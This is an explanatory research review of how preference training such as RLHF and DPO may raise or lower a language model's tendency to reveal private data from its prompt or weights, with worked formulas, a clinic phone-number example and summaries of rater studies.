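# Preference training and the leakage of secrets from prompts: mechanism, evidence and mitigations

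## Preference training and the two ways a secret can leak

In preference training, a stage in making a chatbot, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the developer adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones they chose. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, and noted that models trained this way had revealed sensitive private information. Whether the training itself makes such leaks more likely is a separate, harder question.

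Suppose a clinic's telephone assistant runs on a language model. Before each call, the clinic's software gives the model text that includes a patient's name and number (Ruth Keller, 555-0142) and an instruction to use the number for appointment reminders but not reveal it to callers. Someone rings and asks for Ruth Keller's number without giving their own name. The assistant leaks a secret if it reads out the number, but not if it declines and offers to pass on a message.

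### How private data gets into a prompt

The prompt is everything the model receives before it writes its answer, and the caller's question may be the smallest part of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that built the application, user messages from the person asking, and tool messages from programs such as a database lookup. The list also includes the model's own earlier replies. The clinic's instruction would be a developer message. Keller's number could be in the same message, or a tool could fetch it from the appointment book during the call.

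Many products also have a memory feature, which saves notes from earlier conversations and pastes them into later ones. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, traces how memory, document retrieval and tool connections bring more and more personal data into prompts. Prompts can also hold far more text than before. The original GPT-4 accepted 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), and GPT-4.1 accepted a million.

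Most of this data is there because the assistant needs it to do its job. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that an assistant that does more than chat needs calendars, credentials, health records and financial data. The clinic's assistant, for example, can't send Keller a reminder without some access to her number.

Asking a model outright for the secret now tends to fail. Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models to protect a number, then asked for it directly 160 times in all, and the models refused every time. So the clinic call is the simplest case of a leak, but probably no longer the most common.

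### How preference training works

Developers start from a model that has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt. The formulas below follow *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), which compared models before and after each stage.

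The usual opening stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. With $y_w$ for the example answer, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)]$$

which simply means raising the probability of the examples. If the examples show a receptionist taking messages, the model becomes more likely to take messages. SFT contains no bad answers to steer away from.

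Comparisons supply those. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses one ($y_w$) and rejects the other ($y_l$). In the clinic case, one answer might read out Keller's number while the other offers to take a message.

The developer then trains a second model on these choices, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

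$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of three points to 95%. The training objective has no separate term for privacy, so if raters tend to choose the answer with the number in it, that answer gets the higher score.

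Next comes reinforcement learning, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of answers that score well. The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood after SFT. (Li and colleagues include a further term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.) The part with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose training has lifted the answer with Keller's number from a 10% probability to 40%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that answer now pays a penalty of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 points. A small reward advantage can cover that. The objective also has an exact solution, in which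 each answer's old probability gets multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that solution to do without a separate reward model. It trains on the pairs directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

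Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss compares how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer with how much it has raised that of the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's.

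IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) keeps DPO's pairs but uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap between the two answers, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no raters and rewards an answer when it passes a check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs.

The same formulas also make the model more discreet if raters prefer the answer that takes a message. The effect of preference training on secrets depends on which answers people choose and how far the model generalizes from those choices.

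### Disclosure from the prompt, recall from the weights

When the assistant reads Keller's number to the anonymous caller, it copies the number from its prompt. This is in-context disclosure, in which a model reveals private information from its current prompt, memory or tool results to someone who should not have it. In regurgitation, the model reproduces private text that isn't in the prompt, drawing on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

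The clinic's secret can also leak through regurgitation. Suppose a developer trains a new model on a call transcript that contains Ruth Keller's phone number. A stranger could then ask the model for her number and get 555-0142, even though the prompt contains no clinic record.

A transcript can reach a model's weights through user ratings. When Mireshghallah and Li surveyed providers' policies in 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on an entire conversation once the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, even if the user had opted out of training. Enterprise customers had stronger protection, so a clinic's data would more plausibly reach the weights in another way. The clinic might tune a model on its call logs, or a receptionist might paste a record into a personal account and rate the reply.

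Removing the number from the prompt and asking again distinguishes the two leaks. A model that was copying the number from the prompt can no longer do so. If the right digits still appear, they came from the weights, barring a lucky guess or another source such as a web search.

The training methods differ in how directly they expose the model to private text. SFT and DPO train the model on the text of the rated answers, so a chosen answer containing 555-0142 pushes the model towards producing that number. With PPO, the rated answers are used to train the reward model, and the chatbot receives only a score for each answer it writes. Those scores can convey little about a phone number, though the prompts used during PPO may also contain private data.

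The two kinds of leak also need different remedies. Differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one person's data can change what training produces, limits regurgitation but does not protect a number that the clinic puts in the prompt. Research has focused mainly on leaks from the weights. Mireshghallah and Li counted 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found 48.4% on regurgitation, against 2.0% on agents leaking what is in their context. They think these priorities should be reversed, and consider the danger of word-for-word recall of pre-training text overrated. They take recall from fine-tuning more seriously, because developers repeat these smaller datasets more often and late in training.

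### When repeating the prompt is correct

Most copying from a prompt is harmless, and many tasks require it. Translating a letter, filling in a form and summarising a meeting all involve repeating information the user has supplied. OpenAI gives the example of a user who uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. It counts refusing this request as a violation of its rules, reasoning that the user already has the data, so reformatting it adds little risk. Under the same rules, however, the assistant should give out a mayor's office number and withhold her personal one.

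A list of sensitive data types can't account for this, since a phone number is the same type of data in every case. Contextual integrity accounts for it better, because it holds that sharing information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting it belongs to. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, developed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where the information is not secret. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, list five things that a norm has to specify: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it passes (with consent, say, or in confidence). They note that health privacy law in the United States already works along these lines by naming the proper recipients of different kinds of health information.

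In the clinic, three of the five can stay fixed. The information is always Keller's phone number, and the assistant always sends it. The recipient and the condition change the verdict:

| Recipient | Condition | Passing on the number |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message service | May use it only for the reminder | Correct |
| Nurse at the clinic | Needs to call Keller with a test result | Correct |
| Hospital treating Keller next | Keller has agreed | Correct |
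| Anonymous caller | None | Leak |

The theory doesn't settle every case. Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that some flows of information have no governing norm, and that an established norm can be indefensible if it undermines the purposes of the setting it applies to.

The assistant can also break a norm in less obvious ways than reading the number aloud. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) covers such cases and defines a privacy failure as disclosure of a sensitive fact to a recipient who isn't allowed to have it. The assistant might put Keller's number in the description of a calendar entry that the whole building can open. Or it might withhold the number but mention that it is the same as the bakery's on Mill Street, which a filter that searches for the digits would miss.

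A test for leaks should also check that the model shares what it should, because a model that refuses everyone keeps every secret but is useless to the nurse. *Capable but Careless* (2026) therefore tests whether an agent can share some information and withhold the rest within one task. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other. In the simulated conversations in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), actors played by language models gave the rightful recipients the information they needed, but also gave it to people who had no right to it.

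### The claim and the evidence it needs

The claim that preference training makes models leak secrets is that raters favour answers that use the prompt, training generalises this preference, and the model then reveals secrets in its prompt.

Raters might favour such answers because a reply that picks up the details of a request looks attentive, and usually it is the better reply. Casper and colleagues also point out that raters work quickly, often for a fee per example, and can't give informative feedback on what they don't see. A rater who sees the caller's question but not the clinic's instruction has good reason to choose the answer with the number in it. Evidence on this link comes from experiments in which people choose between answers that differ in how much they take from the prompt, and from the preference datasets themselves. Choices made by a language model standing in for a person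 are weaker evidence.

Generalisation is the least obvious step. Nearly all the copying that raters reward is innocent, such as repeating an order number to the customer who placed the order. The claim requires the model to carry the habit over to Keller's number, despite an explicit instruction. Li and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for a rise in disclosure that they had measured. They argued that comparisons rewarding helpfulness leave a model "more inclined to comply with recent user requests" without any better grasp of why privacy matters, but the rise alone doesn't prove this. Theory can predict when the habit should carry over, but confirming that it does requires comparing the same model before and after each training stage, because SFT on helpful answers could teach the habit before preference training begins. Experiments that change only the reward also help, because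 a fall in disclosure would show that the reward was at least part of the cause.

Evidence that models leak secrets is the easiest to collect, since anyone can plant a number in the prompt of a released model and ask for it. It is also the hardest to interpret, because such a model has usually been through SFT, preference training, RLVR and separate safety training, and a leak doesn't show which of them was responsible. If a model leaks after RLVR alone, raters did not cause the leak. Regurgitation also requires the private text to have been in the training data, which memorisation experiments can test. Raters' preference for answers that use the prompt does not add that text to the training data.

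## Theory: how a preference for disclosing answers changes a model

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how far a given preference among raters would shift a model towards disclosure. The clinic numbers below illustrate this calculation and are not measurements.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

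$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)} \right]$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this by writing down a candidate and showing that nothing beats it. The candidate is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put that in place of $r(y)$ in the objective and the SFT terms cancel, leaving

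$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

Training can't change the first part, because $Z$ depends only on the SFT model and the rewards. The sum in the second part is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on tailoring answers to individual users, gives a second, more intuitive proof using Lagrange multipliers. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so reward minus penalty must be the same for every answer. An answer with one more point of reward than another must therefore also have one more point of penalty, which happens when its probability has grown by an extra factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000.

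The formula doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, because human raters affect it only through $r$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to both RLHF and RLVR, and treats it as a Bayesian update with the SFT model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence.

Now suppose the clinic's assistant has just two possible answers to the anonymous caller. Answer $d$ reads out Keller's number and answer $m$ takes a message. Dividing one optimal probability by the other removes $Z$:

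$$\frac{\pi^*(d)}{\pi^*(m)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(d)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(m)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(d)-r(m)}{\beta}\right)$$

Preference training multiplies the odds of disclosing by the exponential of the reward gap over $\beta$.

### What a 60–40 split among raters does

Suppose raters choose the disclosing answer in 60% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an accurate reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of disclosing rise by a factor of $\exp(\ln 1.5/0.1) = 1.5^{10}$, about 58. If the model disclosed in 5% of calls after SFT, its odds of disclosing rise from 1 to 19 to about 3 to 1, which means it discloses in about 75% of calls.

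If raters choose the disclosing answer in 40% of pairs, the gap is −0.405 and the odds of disclosure fall 58-fold, which takes the disclosure rate from 5% to below 0.1%. With the same algorithm and settings, whether training raises or lowers disclosure depends on whether raters choose the disclosing answer in more or less than half of pairs.

With $q$ for the share of raters who choose disclosure, the two formulas combine into one:

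$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a model that starts at 5%, this gives the following rates of disclosure:

| Raters choosing disclosure | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.4% | 0.09% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 6.0% | 28% | 74% |
| 60% | 7.3% | 75% | 99.4% |

The two right-hand columns are closer to practice. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default for DPO and 0.5 for a summarisation task, while Li and colleagues used 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. But the effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, whereas adding a constant to every score has no effect.

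Close splits among raters are plausible too. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier projects with trained labelers. They argue that training exaggerates such splits, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer. With the penalty, the model reproduces the raters' shares only if $\beta$ is 1 and the SFT model is evenly divided between the answers.

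Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the optimal model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. Training would then no longer exaggerate the raters' preference. But in the clinic example the model would still disclose the number in 60% of calls, and a privacy rule shouldn't depend on how many raters prefer disclosure.

### How real training departs from the formula

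The worked example makes three assumptions that don't hold in practice: the reward model is accurate, training reaches the optimum, and only two answers are possible.

The reward model Li and colleagues used picked the rater's choice in 69% of held-out pairs. Some of the misses must come from disagreement among raters, since even a perfect reward model would match only 60% of choices on a pair that splits raters 60–40. But small errors in the reward model matter because training magnifies them too. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the reward gap changes the odds of disclosure by a factor of about seven. An error of a little over 0.4 against disclosure would make training reduce disclosure even when raters prefer it 60% of the time.

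Actual training also tends not to reach the optimum, because PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the objective and developers often stop early. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but can't eliminate it, since training still moves the model toward a skewed target. In the clinic example, a model stopped partway might disclose in 20% of calls instead of 75%.

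Training can instead overshoot when developers reset the reference, meaning that they take the trained model as the new starting point and measure the KL penalty from there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore take the clinic's model from 5% to 99.4%. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's scores, but resets produced better answers by the true measure of quality than a lower $\beta$ did.

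A network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in this case, a small $\beta$ favours any reachable model with a higher reward, however far it is from the starting model. The likely result is mode collapse, in which the model gives only a few stock answers. The clinic's model could then give every caller the same reply, which may or may not disclose the secret.

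Real models can also produce far more than two answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out this general case for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Their theorem covers any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't. Applied to secrets, it implies that disclosure rises if the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is larger among disclosing answers than among discreet ones, with each answer weighted by its probability before training.

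Averaging exponentials gives a lot of weight to rare high scores. Suppose every discreet answer scores 0, while 95% of disclosing answers score −0.5 and the other 5%, which are unusually warm and helpful, score +1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the few warm answers multiply the odds of disclosure by about 1,100, even though the median and mean scores of disclosing answers are both below 0. A developer who checked only average scores would expect the odds to fall.

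Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward gaps predict behaviour. They took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had the higher average score and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the reward gap sets the direction of change, though the experiment tested sycophancy rather than disclosure, and it selected among replies instead of training the model.

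The formula also treats each prompt separately, so strictly it applies only to prompts used in training. If those included no clinic calls, any change in the clinic's assistant is a side effect of training on other prompts. Some side effect is likely because the network uses the same weights for all prompts, but the formula doesn't give its size.

### A reward with two features

The claim that preference training causes leaks depends on raters' ordinary preferences carrying over to secrets. A deliberately simple reward model shows how that could happen. Let it score answers on two features:

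$$r(x,y) = a\,A(x,y) + s\,S(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer responds to the question using information from the prompt, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is 1 if the answer reveals something the prompt marks as secret. Training on comparisons sets the weights $a$ and $s$.

Suppose every comparison is like the one with the customer who asks for an order number, and none involves a secret. One answer gives the number and the other tells the customer to look it up. Their scores differ by $a$, and if raters choose the first answer 60% of the time, training sets $a$ to 0.405. $S$ is 0 for both answers in every pair, so $s$ drops out of the difference and the loss does not depend on it, which means that if $s$ starts at zero, it stays there.

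In the clinic example, reading out Keller's number both answers the caller from the prompt and reveals a secret, so the gap under this reward model is $a + s$. When $s = 0$, the gap is 0.405, and training to the optimum raises the disclosure rate from 5% to 75%, even though no rater approved of revealing a secret.

An $s$ of −0.405 cancels the pull towards disclosure, but that only holds disclosure at its starting rate of 5%. Getting the rate below 0.1% takes a gap of about −0.405, and so an $s$ of about −0.81. The weight needed can be larger when there are many possible answers. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing a behaviour. In the example with the few warm answers, that penalty is 0.70, even though the average disclosing answer already scores below the discreet one.

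The reward model can learn a negative $s$ only from pairs in which one answer reveals the secret and the other keeps it. If both answers reveal Keller's number and one is more polite, $s$ cancels again. The reward model also needs enough of the useful pairs. If the disclosing answer is preferred in 40 of 100 such pairs, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2, and an error of that size changes the odds of disclosure about 7.7-fold when $\beta$ is 0.1.

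A reward model that couldn't tell secrets from other information would do worse. If it used a single weight for all answers drawn from the prompt, and 1% of pairs involved secrets, raters' objections would lower that weight only from 0.405 to about 0.397, leaving the clinic's secret almost as exposed as before.

The best reply to this argument is that real reward models have many more than two features. They usually start out as language models trained on a great deal of text about confidentiality, and the clinic's secret comes with an explicit instruction. Ordinary comparisons contain many instructions, such as "answer in French" or "keep to three sentences". Suppose that, other things being equal, raters choose the answer that follows the instruction 70% of the time. Breaking an instruction then gets a weight of −0.847, which outweighs the 0.405 for answering the question. The clinic gap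 becomes −0.442 and disclosure falls to about 0.06%, again with no secrets in the training data.

So comparisons that contain no secrets could push the clinic's model either way. Theory alone can't settle which, because the outcome depends on whether raters care more about following instructions or about getting the question answered, and on whether they can see the instructions.

### Secrets that are not in the prompt

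If the prompt doesn't contain Keller's record, a model that has never seen her phone number and guesses at random has a one in ten billion chance of getting it right in each sample, because the number has ten digits including the area code.

The exact optimum is misleading here because PPO scores only answers that the model has written. Suppose a reward model had memorised the number and scored it three points above every other answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula would multiply the number's odds by about ten trillion, and the optimal model would recite it 99.9% of the time. Training would never reach that optimum, because the number can't be rewarded if it never appears in a sample.

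If an answer has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For Keller's number, a million samples give a 0.01% chance, and a 50% chance takes about seven billion. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every string some positive probability, but that very rare ones are "effectively invisible". *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that extra passes through a stored set of samples can't recover an answer that isn't in it.

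In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment close to the phone number case. They used reinforcement learning to teach models one exact film quotation, rewarding them only when the whole quotation appeared. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned it after a plateau of 40 steps. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, although 0.5% is still fifty million times the chance of guessing a random ten-digit number. A program gave the rewards in this experiment, but human raters could hardly do better, because they can't reward an answer they never see.

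Wu and colleagues found a milder version of the same limit in RLVR on reasoning problems. They made six comparisons, giving the trained model and its base model many attempts at each problem. Problems that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. Reasoning problems are a generous test because a model can work out a solution it has never seen, whereas it can't work out a secret such as Keller's phone number.

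However, Clay and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can teach a behaviour the model almost never shows if the reward gives partial credit, such as a higher score for text closer to the target. A reward that rose with each correct digit would let a model find Keller's number in about a hundred guesses. But raters who don't know the number can't supply that kind of reward, because a number with one wrong digit looks just as good to them as the right one. The reward model would have to have memorised the digits and to score near misses above wild guesses. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, call the reward "a low information signal" for memorisation, and they found that very little of a reward model's training text passed to the model trained with it.

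Regurgitated text must therefore enter the weights some other way, most obviously because the model memorised it earlier, for instance during SFT on call transcripts. Once the model produces Keller's number in 1% of its answers, reinforcement learning can reward those answers, and the 60–40 preference would raise their share to about 37%. Clay and colleagues found that models that had first practised the film quotation in fine-tuning then learned it quickly from the reward. The KL penalty can also preserve what the model memorised during SFT, since it holds the model close to its starting point. When Pappu and colleagues weakened the penalty, less of the memorised text survived.

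Direct training on answers that contain the secret is another route, and here DPO differs from PPO. Each step of DPO changes the weights in the direction

$$\beta\, w \left[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $\nabla$ marks the direction that raises each quantity fastest. The factor $w$ is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen answer. The first term raises the probability of the chosen text, digits included, so the model doesn't have to stumble on the number. Nor do raters have to approve of leaks: an answer that quite properly gives Keller's number to a nurse teaches the same digits.

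This effect is weaker when both answers contain the number, because the two terms push its digits in opposite directions and partly cancel. It is also weaker when the number is in the prompt, because the model can then raise the chosen answer's probability by copying the number better, without memorising it. The pressure to memorise is greatest when the chosen answer contains private text that its prompt doesn't. Pappu and colleagues found that IPO, a close relative of DPO, made the model memorise more of the preference data than reinforcement learning did.

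Repeated exposure to the training prompts is a third, weaker route. PPO uses prompts only as context, but a model given Keller's record many times may repeat her number in its answers. Rewarding those answers makes the digits more probable, and some of that increase might persist when the record is no longer in the prompt. Pappu and colleagues found that models rarely memorised prompts this way, even after 70 passes through the data, though it happened more often under a weaker KL penalty.

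Li and colleagues use a PPO objective with an extra text-prediction term. This term works just like pre-training, so the model can memorize private details in the text it trains on, even if the reward plays no part.

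## Studies of raters: do people prefer answers that copy the prompt?

Two early projects on summaries found that raters preferred text copied from the input, strongly in one and slightly in the other. In a later survey, about half the participants chose or accepted a message that revealed more than the one they had written. But none of these studies measured how often raters choose an answer that repeats a secret in ordinary preference data, the comparisons developers collect to make a chatbot more helpful. More recent work on reward models and LLM judges (language models that grade answers in place of people) didn't measure this either. So the evidence that raters favour disclosure is indirect, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

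### Summaries that copied whole sentences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Paid raters saw four summaries of each text and picked the best. The researchers trained the main models with PPO, using a reward model fitted to 60,000 of these choices.

The models became what the paper calls "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The researchers also counted how many summaries opened with the first three words of the source, and checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy:

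| Training after pre-training | Copied opening, Reddit | Copied opening, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 10.4% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Preference training | 28.3% | 77.6% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT | 1.5% | 9.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then preference training | 7.9% | 16.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Preference training increased copying from both starting points, while SFT alone barely changed it. The instructions help explain why, since they told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. A sentence copied from an article is nearly always true to it. These small models often swapped names or garbled sentences when they paraphrased, so raters who cared only about accuracy would have rewarded copying.

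Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were also taking a shortcut by mainly checking whether a summary was copied, which is quick to do. Raters preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers took this as a sign that raters weren't judging quality as intended. Agreement on Reddit posts was also low. The researchers picked the same summary as the raters 46% of the time and as each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

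However, the raters' preference didn't fully determine how much a model copied. The model that had SFT before preference training copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news, even though raters preferred the model that copied more in 80% and 74% of comparisons. The KL penalty should have roughly this effect. Chatbot developers usually run SFT before preference training, so the lower copying rates are the better guide to current practice.

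### The same task with closer supervision

A year later, an overlapping team at OpenAI took more care with its raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 64,832 pairwise comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The team wrote detailed instructions for the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

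This time preference training changed copying only a little. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. After training, that share rose from 49.0% to 53.3% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters and fell from 48.9% to 46.0% in one with 6.7 billion.

Raters still slightly preferred summaries that copied more. When the smaller SFT model wrote both summaries, raters chose the one that copied more 58% of the time. They did so 56% of the time for the larger SFT model and 53% for the larger model after preference training. The standard error was about two points, so 53% is close to an even split. When the researchers compared the smaller SFT model's summaries, they chose the one that copied more 62% of the time, so hurried raters can't be the whole explanation.

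Sometimes the copied text was better. On news articles, raters gave the article's first three sentences 6.2 out of 7 on average and the published highlights 5.5. Stiennon and colleagues looked at the 20 cases where raters had favoured the copied sentences most strongly. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

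The two-answer formula predicts a far larger effect than these results show. At the final models' $\beta$ of 0.05, it would turn a 58–42 preference into a more than 600-fold rise in the odds of the preferred behaviour. The likely reason for the mismatch is that 58% is a raw share. Summaries that copied more also differed in accuracy, coverage and other things that raters care about, so the figure is a poor measure of how much they valued copying itself. The same caution applies to any raw percentage of people who pick a more revealing answer.

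The change can't be attributed entirely to better supervision, because the later models were also larger and all started from SFT, and the two papers measured copying differently. Both results are also old. Current models paraphrase far more accurately than GPT-2 did, so copying probably has much less of an advantage with raters now. The copying was also harmless, because the Reddit posts were already public.

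### Choosing a message that reveals more

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, came closer to testing the leakage of secrets. They recruited 300 adults in the United States and assigned each person one of six situations, such as replying to a friend who wants help with a job application, or posting on Facebook as a therapist. Participants wrote their own message, then saw one drafted by an AI agent and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both looked good. The researchers had picked situations in which the agent's draft revealed every sensitive detail on a prepared list, such as another job candidate's traumatic experience. The survey didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen.

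In all, 48% preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. Participants then rated how harmful it would be to disclose each detail. Their own messages had disclosed an average of 15.7% of the details they considered harmful. The messages they chose disclosed 38.4%, or 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the agent's draft.

This is the best evidence that people overlook leaks when they aren't thinking about privacy, but it doesn't show that they prefer leaks. A slight majority (52%) preferred their own draft, which usually revealed less. Training a model on those choices would push it to disclose less.

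The reasons people gave make that majority look less reassuring. The researchers grouped participants by behaviour and stated reasons. In two groups, 60 people chose their own draft without mentioning privacy, often because it sounded more like them. A rater comparing two model-written answers wouldn't have that reason. In another group, 85 people rejected the agent's draft and cited privacy. In two further groups, 122 people chose the agent's draft or accepted both, mostly because they found it useful.

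The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence about preference training. The two drafts differed in polish and length as well as in what they revealed. The participants also judged a message they would send themselves, while paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's request. But these participants had seen the private data and knew who would receive the message, which is more than many raters know.

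### What predicts choices in ordinary preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed choices that raters had made during ordinary chatbot development. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or more relevant. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. It was right for 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

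Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, and raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. These estimates hold the other features equal, so they are better inputs to the theory than the raw shares from the summary experiments. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a 56–44 preference would multiply the odds of a behaviour by about 11.

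But none of the listed features covers copying from the prompt or privacy. The closest are relevance and informativeness, and a good answer can have both without repeating anything private. The analysis also left out hh-rlhf's harmlessness comparisons, which probably contain more of the raters' objections to leaks.

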